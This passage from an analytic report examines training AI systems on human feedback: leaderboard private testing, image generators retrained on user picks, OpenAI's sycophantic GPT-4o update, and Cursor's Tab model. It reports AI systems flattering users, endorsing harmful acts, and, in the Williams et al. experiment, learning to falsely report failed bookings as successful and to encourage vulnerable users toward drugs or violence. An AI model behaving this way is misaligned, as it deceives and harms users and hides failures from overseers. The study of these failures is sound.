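LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the boost depended on the spread of scores in the simulation, which was an arbitrary choice. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that this boost would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not meaningfully different.

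A rough calculation supports the operators' estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a random error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such errors averages about 2.25 times that, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. For Meta's 27 variants, the excess would be about 13 points. That is much less than 100 points, but it could still change the order of closely ranked models. The operators are also right that a 17-point gap between two copies is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would still gain on average.

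Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere had itself tested nine variants in early 2025.

Private testing also gives companies data on what voters ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

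The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allow companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. As the operators promised, if a model was tested before release, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on it afterwards. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only a variant that the company releases can get a public score. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies.

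New votes are a good remedy for the winner's curse, because the luck that helped a variant win the private test doesn't carry over to them. But they can't correct a bias that voters share. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version separately. If the customised version had won votes through its style rather than better answers, more votes would only have confirmed its lead.

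## Retraining image generators on the pictures users pick

When someone types "butterfly going to the bathroom" into the image generator Midjourney, it returns four pictures, and the user can enlarge one. The enlarged picture may become training data for later generators. JourneyDB, a research dataset of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users enlarged. People also post their favourites online, where developers collect images for training. LAION-5B, a very large dataset gathered from the web, already includes generated pictures.

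Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what would happen if this retraining were repeated for many rounds. In their model, a generator produces K pictures, a user picks one by the Luce rule, and the next generator trains only on the picks. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop, because each generator learns from the output of the last. Earlier studies of such loops left out the picking and found that the pictures could deteriorate badly. With picking, the pictures gradually become more like what users prefer, but also less varied. The evidence is proofs and simulations, not observations of a commercial generator.

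### How picks change the mix

The training data in this loop contain no scores and no rejected pictures, unlike the paired comparisons in RLHF. The only trace of people's preferences is how often each kind of picture appears among the winners. If w(x) = exp(r(x)) is a picture's choice weight, then

new share of x = old share of x × average of [K × w(x) / (w(x) + total weight of the K − 1 rivals)]

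where the average is over the rivals that might appear beside it. The multiplier can't exceed K, so with four pictures per choice, no picture can more than quadruple its share in one round. With very many candidates, the rule becomes simpler:

new share = old share × w(x) / average weight

Suppose half of a generator's pictures are painterly and half are photographic, and the painterly ones have twice the choice weight. With very many candidates per choice, the odds in favour of painterly pictures double every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 1, a share of 97%. A realistic grid of four candidates is not much slower, reaching 94% after five rounds.

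If users choose carelessly and the advantage falls to 1.1, the painterly picture wins a straight choice between the two kinds 52% of the time instead of 67%. This noise slows the loop but doesn't change the end result. The share of painterly pictures is only 62% after five rounds and takes about 36 rounds to reach 97%.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved a general version of this. They added a random amount to each picture's score to represent lapses in judgement and differences in taste. If that amount follows the same distribution for every picture, the loop ends at the same point as it would without the added randomness.

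Noise that differs between pictures can change the outcome. With very many candidates, the loop selects for the highest average weight rather than the highest average score, and weights grow exponentially with scores. A picture that always scores 1 has a weight of 2.7. One that scores 3 half the time and −1 the other half has the same average score but an average weight of 10.2, so it would displace the first picture even though people like it no better on average.

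### Gains that use up variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average choice weight rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of the weights / highest weight

The guaranteed gain is therefore proportional to how much the pictures differ in appeal. With very many candidates, the actual gain is the variance of the weights divided by their average. In the example with weights of 2 and 1, the average starts at 1.5 and the variance at 0.25, so the first round adds 0.17 to the average. After five rounds, almost all the pictures are painterly and the variance is 0.03, so the next round adds about 0.015.

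The process stops when every remaining picture has the same score. By a further theorem, the remaining pictures are the top-scored ones that the first generator could already make, in their original proportions to one another. If ten styles tied for first place, all ten would remain and the rest would disappear. A picture that the first generator could not make would never appear, even if users would have loved it.

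The loop is also closely related to RLHF. With very many candidates, a picture's share after t rounds is proportional to its starting share × exp(t × score). This matches the formula for the ideal RLHF model with penalty strength τ = 1/t, so five rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as RLHF with τ at 0.2, and ten rounds the same effect as τ at 0.1. An RLHF developer chooses how strongly to penalise moving away from the starting model, whereas in the loop the equivalent penalty weakens with every round. This can happen without anyone building a reward model or intending to optimise preferences.

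### A classifier in place of users

To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, a generator trained on these photographs produced 50,000 new pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 for retraining, using scores from an image classifier that was about 92% accurate.

In the first test, a picture's score was the classifier's confidence that it showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the generator collapsed to producing aeroplanes, as the theory predicts.

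The scoring rule in the second test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This test is more worrying because the rule didn't single out any particular class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so those became more common and the rest became rarer. Three independent runs gave similar results. The individual pictures apparently didn't get worse, since a measure of how many looked realistic went up. But a measure that compares the whole set with the real photographs got worse, mainly because the classes were so unevenly represented.

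People could cause the same kind of side effect. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings of generated pictures, warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich backgrounds. A reward model trained on those ratings selected pictures for LAION-Aesthetics, another web dataset.

However, aeroplanes and cats competed in this experiment only because the generator took no requests. On Midjourney, all four pictures are made from the same request, so users' picks can't replace cats with aeroplanes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the theory applies separately to each request, so a collapse would affect whatever the request doesn't specify. For a request for a doctor that doesn't mention age, if users give younger-looking doctors 1.1 times the weight, an even mix of younger- and older-looking doctors would become 97% younger-looking after the same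 36 or so rounds.

### When chance decides

The theorems assume an unlimited number of picks in each round. With N picks, the share of a kind of picture among them varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(share × (1 − share) / N)

With 100 picks and a share of 50%, chance alone gives the share a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An advantage of 2 moves the share by 17 points in the first round, far more than chance is likely to, but an advantage of 1.1 moves it by only 2.4 points. After five rounds with an advantage of 1.1, the painterly share would average about 62%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Painterly images would therefore be in the minority roughly one time in seven, despite being more popular.

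As in the earlier example of formal and chatty answers, these chance movements carry over from round to round. If the loop runs until only one kind is left, and both started with half, the more popular kind wins with a probability of about

advantage^N / (1 + advantage^N)

This is a standard approximation from population genetics, where it describes how a slightly useful gene spreads through a small population.

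| Picks per round | Advantage of 1.01 | Advantage of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 100 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When there are few picks per round, noise can change which kind of image the generator ends up producing. At 10 picks per round, an advantage of 2 makes the better-liked kind almost certain to win, but if careless picking cuts the advantage to 1.1, its chance falls to 72%.

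Rare kinds of picture are more likely to die out. If only one of 100 pictures is of a certain kind, and that kind has an advantage of 1.1, it will die out about 82% of the time. Even with an advantage of 2, it dies out about 20% of the time. A popular service collects far more than 100 picks, but an unusual style for an unusual request may get only a few.

When users have no preference between two kinds of picture, chance alone usually takes many rounds of retraining to eliminate one of them. Starting from an even split, with 100 picks per round, it takes about 140 rounds on average. Few developers would retrain a generator that often on only its own output.

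### Real data as an anchor

Developers can limit the collapse by mixing real pictures into every round:

new share = α × share in the real data + (1 − α) × share among the picks

where α is the proportion of real data. The table shows where the painterly share settles if the real pictures are half painterly and half photographic, again with very many candidates per choice.

| Real data in each round | Advantage of 2 | Advantage of 1.1 |
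|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 68% |
| 50% | 64% | 52% |

A little real data keeps both kinds of picture in the mix, but keeping them close to even takes a lot. Real data also limits how far the generator can move towards what people like. Noise now affects where the mix settles as well as how fast it gets there, because a weak preference can't move the mix as far from the real data as a strong one can. Real data also brings back kinds that have disappeared by chance, much as Picbreeder's archive kept pictures available that nobody had chosen lately.

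Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that starts from the real data and keeps mixing them in will always have a higher average choice weight than those data. If the proportion of real data, α, exceeds (K − 1)/K, they also prove a limit on how far the generator can move. With four candidates and 90% real data, for example, no picture can become more than 1.5 times as common as it was in the real data. Zhao and colleagues add that above the same threshold the loop has only one possible end point, whatever the starting mix, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of at least 1/(K × (1 − α)) per round.

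For four candidates, the theorem's threshold is 75% real data, which seems much stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two-thirds of the data were real, which would satisfy the theorem only if every choice were between two pictures, yet the classes stayed roughly even, and the average score rose and then levelled off. The threshold rises with the number of candidates, but with infinitely many, any amount of real data is enough, provided that the top-scored pictures are already among them. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens in between.

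### Shared bias and sabotage

If the retraining uses no real data, a bias that users share can completely change which pictures the generator ends up making. Zhao and colleagues prove that even a tiny systematic change in the scores can do this if some pictures score just below the best.

Suppose users would give painterly pictures 1.1 times as much weight as photographic ones if they saw both at full size. But they choose from small previews, where photographic pictures look sharper, which multiplies the photographic weight by 1.2. Photographic pictures then have a net advantage of about 1.09, and their share will eventually approach 100%, although users like them less. With 10% real data in each round, their share would settle at 67%.

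Some people might mislead the system on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad pictures on a rival's site. They prove that the average weight still rises if the correlation between the saboteurs' choice weights and those of ordinary users is positive or zero, but may fall if it is negative.

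They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who liked aeroplanes best, cars second, and so on down to trucks. In each round, they reversed 20% of the comparisons used to train a reward model, which then selected 25,000 of 50,000 pictures for retraining the generator. When the reversals were random, the generator still made a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars, but the average score fluctuated and results varied a lot between runs. The random reversals did more harm than the theorems on random noise would suggest, perhaps because each reward model learned from a limited sample.

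When an algorithm chose the most damaging comparisons to reverse, the average score fell steadily and the generator mostly made pictures from the three least-liked classes. Using a reward model to select the pictures probably helped the attackers, since a few well-chosen reversals could change the model's scores for every picture.

Mixing in real data did not repair this damage. It moved the classes back towards the even balance in the original photographs, but not towards what users liked. Wei and Zhang's theorem on mixing in real data gives only a minimum for the average weight. If the correlation is negative, this minimum is below the starting level, which allows the average to fall but doesn't prove that it will.

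### Two tastes in one loop

Users who pick the "wrong" pictures may just have different tastes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied a retraining loop without real data in which each choice follows one of two conflicting preferences, selected at random. The formula is the same as for sabotage, and the two cases differ only in whether success means satisfying one group's preferences or both groups'. So no one can tell from the picks alone whether a minority is dishonest or just has unusual tastes.

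Suppose users give painterly pictures twice the weight of photographic ones in 60% of choices, and do the reverse in the other 40%. With very many candidates to choose from, repeated retraining settles at 80% painterly and 20% photographic pictures. Both kinds survive because when one becomes rare, the people who like it have fewer such pictures to choose from, so each is more likely to be picked. But photographic pictures disappear if fewer than a third of choices favour them.

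Minority tastes fare better when both groups' preferences are stronger. If each group gives its favourite ten times the weight, the 60:40 split in choices leads to a mix of about 62% to 38%, and a minority taste disappears only if it drives fewer than one in 11 choices. Falahati and colleagues prove that as the two tastes move further apart, each taste's final share approaches the share of choices it drives. In an idealised case, this mix is also what bargaining theory defines as a fair compromise between two parties with unequal influence.

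The theorem assumes that no other picture is a good enough compromise to spread. Suppose each group gives its own favourite a weight of 10 and the other group's favourite a weight of 1, while both give a third picture a weight of 7. If the groups are the same size, the third picture would take over completely. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the generator collapsed towards a compromise when the two favourites were close together.

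Zhao and colleagues found that differences in taste don't prevent a collapse, but they represented those differences by drawing a new random amount for each picture on offer. That doesn't describe a user who consistently prefers photographs, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict this one.

Falahati and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several preferences, each for a different class. They measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. That number was 1.0 with one preference, 3.0 with two equally frequent preferences, and 5.4 with five. When two preferences governed 70% and 30% of the choices, it was only 1.04, so one class had almost completely taken over. A 70:30 mix should have given 1.8 if the preferences were as strongly opposed as the theorem's ideal case requires. Either they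 were less opposed than that, or the retraining departed from the theory in some other way.

### Changing tastes and connected generators

Users' tastes may also change as they look at a generator's pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences move a little towards the generator's average picture in each round. Retraining without real data can then end at any single picture, because the generator makes nothing else and users have learned to like it.

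The theorem that one picture eventually dominates requires that picture to start with a large lead, not just the "initial advantage" mentioned in the paper's summary. If the pictures have unrelated features, that picture must already make up over 87.5% of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it. With enough real data, the generator and the users' tastes again have a single end point.

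Generators also learn from one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that train on each other's data, such as an image generator and a program that writes captions. They prove that training stabilises if both models use enough real data. But training one model on more human picks can make its output less like what its users want in the long run. The picks change the first model's output, which changes the second model, whose output then becomes training data for the first. In their experiments, too, more picking did not always help.

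Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extended the analysis to larger networks, without any human selection. One of their theorems gives conditions under which a network near an equilibrium will return to it, and another gives an upper limit on how different the models can remain from one another. Suppose every model trains half on its own real data and half on an equal mix of all the models' output, and reproduces its training data perfectly. Each model's average output ends up half as far from the overall average as the average of its real data. Since variance depends on squared distance, the variance between the models' averages is a quarter of the variance between the averages of their real data.

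They tested this with four generators, three of which had real pictures of only two or three CIFAR-10 classes. The generators generally became more alike when they used more synthetic data or had stronger links to one another. Generators that trained only on their own output did not become more alike, but this was because their retraining was unstable, not because they had kept useful differences.

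## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the flattering update of April 2025

Chatbot developers also retrain their models on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled people's anger. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the cafe "has potential". Researchers call such excessive flattery or agreement sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

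The cafe example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI published two explanations of its own.

### Several changes at once

In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

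The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

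An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the gap by 0.15 in favour of flattery. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the formula for the ideal RLHF model, with τ at 0.1, gives these results:

| Changes made | Flattering answer's lead in score | How often the model flatters |
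|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 2% |
| One | −0.25 | 8% |
| Two | −0.10 | 27% |
| Three | +0.05 | 62% |

Together, the three changes would raise flattery by 60 percentage points. A developer who tested each change separately would see a rise of six points each time, and might expect a total of 18.

OpenAI's two posts don't give the weights of the reward signals, the number of clicks or the results of the user trial. They also don't compare models trained with and without the thumbs signal, which one would need to work out how much of the flattery it caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That fits OpenAI's account but leaves out the other changes.

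### How the update passed its tests

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version without choosing it, and they seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tried a handful of versions this way, and that users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

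Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, told OpenAI that the update's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process had no specific test for it. The company launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later said that launching it was the wrong call.

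The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied on much the same evidence: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to flatter because flattery gets thumbs-up clicks, it should also do well in a test that counts them. Picking the most popular of several versions is also a form of best-of-n with users as the judge, so it favours the version that best exploits users' biases.

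OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases also don't show how often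 ChatGPT caused the crisis rather than just being in use when it happened.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer helped them, which may not become clear until much later. Someone who asks about leaving a job to start a weak business may be grateful for encouragement today and regret it next year, after the developer has used the thumbs-up in training.

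If we treat clicks as an estimate of benefit, the expected squared error of the average of n clicks is

bias² + variance / n

Collecting more clicks reduces random error but not systematic bias. The developer gets a more precise estimate of approval and becomes more confident even when the answer people liked was the less helpful one.

Another weakness of thumbs ratings, which paired comparisons don't share, is that users normally rate only the answer they received. Someone who enjoyed a flattering answer therefore doesn't usually see a frank one to compare it with. Coding tools that record whether programmers accept or reject a suggestion also collect judgements of single outputs.

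### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often chatbots side with their users. The researchers gave 11 models 11,587 prompts: general requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

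The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a post about someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is less clear. For general advice, the figure is 48% and the human rate is 39%. According to a caption, the 48% is a difference from the human rate, which would put the models at 87%, but "48% more often" would normally mean about 58%. The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit position, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions counted.

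Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. The first also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

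The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4o. According to a preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

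The table shows the estimated effect of getting the approving reply instead of the critical one. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, and trust was on one from 0 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
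| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Approval reduced willingness to make amends by 28%, 21% and 10% relative to the critical reply. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgements.

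The third row of the table matters most for training on clicks, because it shows that people gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends. The difference was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, but a company that averages millions of ratings can easily detect it, and so can a reward model. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or honest, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over advice.

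The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from dislike of the critical chatbot, which was instructed to find fault whether or not the user deserved it. The live conversations were also about ambiguous disputes, so some participants may have done nothing wrong and owed no apology. The two experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem, since the Reddit forum had already judged those people to be in the wrong. No participant compared the two kinds of reply side by side, so the study measures a difference between groups' ratings. This is similar to how thumbs-up buttons collect feedback, but it isn't direct evidence of which reply people would choose if they saw both.

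The researchers tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was already sycophantic before the April update. This fits OpenAI's view that user feedback amplified the problem rather than creating it.

### When 2% of users reward harmful answers

About five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a controlled experiment how badly training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' ratings and used the new version in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, can learn from ratings of single answers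 and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

In one scenario, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations with people who felt drawn to drugs, violence or theft. The researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging them, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept advising everyone else properly. It could distinguish the two groups because each conversation included a description of the user, and the gameable ones came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The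 result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This can happen even when a large majority of users are sensible. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while the other 98% do the reverse. A model that has to treat everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which averages +0.96, compared with −0.96 for encouragement. But a model that can recognise the 2% does best by encouraging them and giving everyone else sound advice, which averages +1.

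Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A chatbot can learn much more about its users, especially if it remembers earlier conversations.

They also tried several safeguards:

- **Adding safety data.** Ordinary safety-training examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.
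- **Filtering the conversations.** A second language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and began talking people out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.
- **Standard tests.** Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2% gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data even improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully.

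The model's written reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that some users would give harmful answers the best ratings. The experiment therefore can't show how many ChatGPT users would do this, but it does show that average ratings and general tests can miss harm that affects only a few people. OpenAI's flattering update was easier to catch because so many people could see it.

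### The case for keeping the buttons

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users know what they wanted from a conversation, while a paid rater has to guess, and users' clicks are free. Paid raters wouldn't remove the bias either. An earlier Anthropic paper, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), found that sycophancy was common among AI assistants and that human preference judgements were probably part of the cause.

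Users also helped to expose the flattering version. Trial users had liked it, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as it was released. Perhaps people who complain in public differ from those who click on ratings, or perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating over many answers. Either way, the written complaints contained information that the average rating lacked.

User feedback seems safest when it identifies possible faults and something else judges them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. A separate model with web access checks the new model's answers to the same requests. If a user flags an error wrongly, the test gains an unnecessary question, but the model isn't taught a false answer. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the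 larger of the two new models, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good, take expert testers' impressions more seriously, and invite volunteers to try some models early. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback by August 2025, according to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which doesn't describe the change.

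Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but how much better depends on how the company measures it. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had done well on daily returns, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. Measuring whether people's problems had improved would avoid this bias towards flattery, but the data would be much harder to collect.

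OpenAI also has a commercial reason to please its users. In October 2025, after complaints that the newer GPT-5 was cold, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some people remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, still used it every day, and many of them protested.

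GPT-5 was nevertheless less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

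These are large improvements, but a test is less convincing when the developer has trained the model on a similar score, because over-optimisation could improve the score more than the behaviour. The figures from real conversations are better evidence, though they too depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. User preferences still played a part in GPT-5. The component that chooses which of its models answers learns continuously from signals such as which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

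Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's August 2026 report has no sycophancy score, but it includes a test of whether the models encourage emotional reliance, a related but different problem. In long simulated conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 98.9% for the previous model. These conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI found no increase in unacceptable replies in its trials with users. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its latest models were its least sycophantic so far. In September 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* described five informal tests in which ChatGPT mostly resisted flattery. ChatGPT agreed more readily that social media makes people lonelier than that it makes them happier, but that could be an honest judgement.

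In a broader test, researchers at Stanford repeated the prompts from papers on 50 known habits of language models, using 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the habits had practically disappeared in newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had become stronger, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figures, which compare GPT-5 with one unusually flattering predecessor on conversations like those people have with ChatGPT.

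## Code suggestions trained on what programmers accept: Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its developers have trained models on users' reactions within hours of collecting them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. When it shows a suggestion, the programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting enough choices for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.

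Programmers may be less likely to approve of bad output than people chatting with ChatGPT, because they are about to use the code and some mistakes show up as soon as they run it. But they decide whether to accept a Tab suggestion in a moment, usually before running anything.

### When to show nothing

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. Jain cites the programmer Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

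Cursor trained the Tab model itself to make this decision. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion only above that level. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one.

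The threshold applies to each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate will be higher than the threshold. If the chances of acceptance were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that showed every suggestion above 25% would have an acceptance rate of 62.5%.

The simple reward also favours easy suggestions. A closing bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance earns only 0.15, though the function would save far more typing. Jain says the real reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size.

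Random error causes a problem here that it doesn't cause in paired comparisons, because the model compares the acceptance rate with a fixed threshold of 25%. Suppose programmers do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. A suggestion they want 19% of the time then gets accepted just over 25% of the time (0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1), so the model will start showing suggestions it should have held back. If programmers instead overlook a fifth of the suggestions they would have wanted, the model will hold back anything they want less than 31% of the time. More data won't correct either error, because the mistakes shift the acceptance rate itself.

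### The policy gradient

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient. A policy is a model that chooses actions, which here means choosing what to suggest. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes each choice more probable if it earned a positive reward and less probable if it earned a negative one. The theorem behind the method is

slope of the average reward = average of (reward × slope of log probability of the choice)

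where both slopes show the effect of small changes to the model's internal settings. The developer can therefore find out how to improve the model from the suggestions it made and the users' responses, without a reward model.

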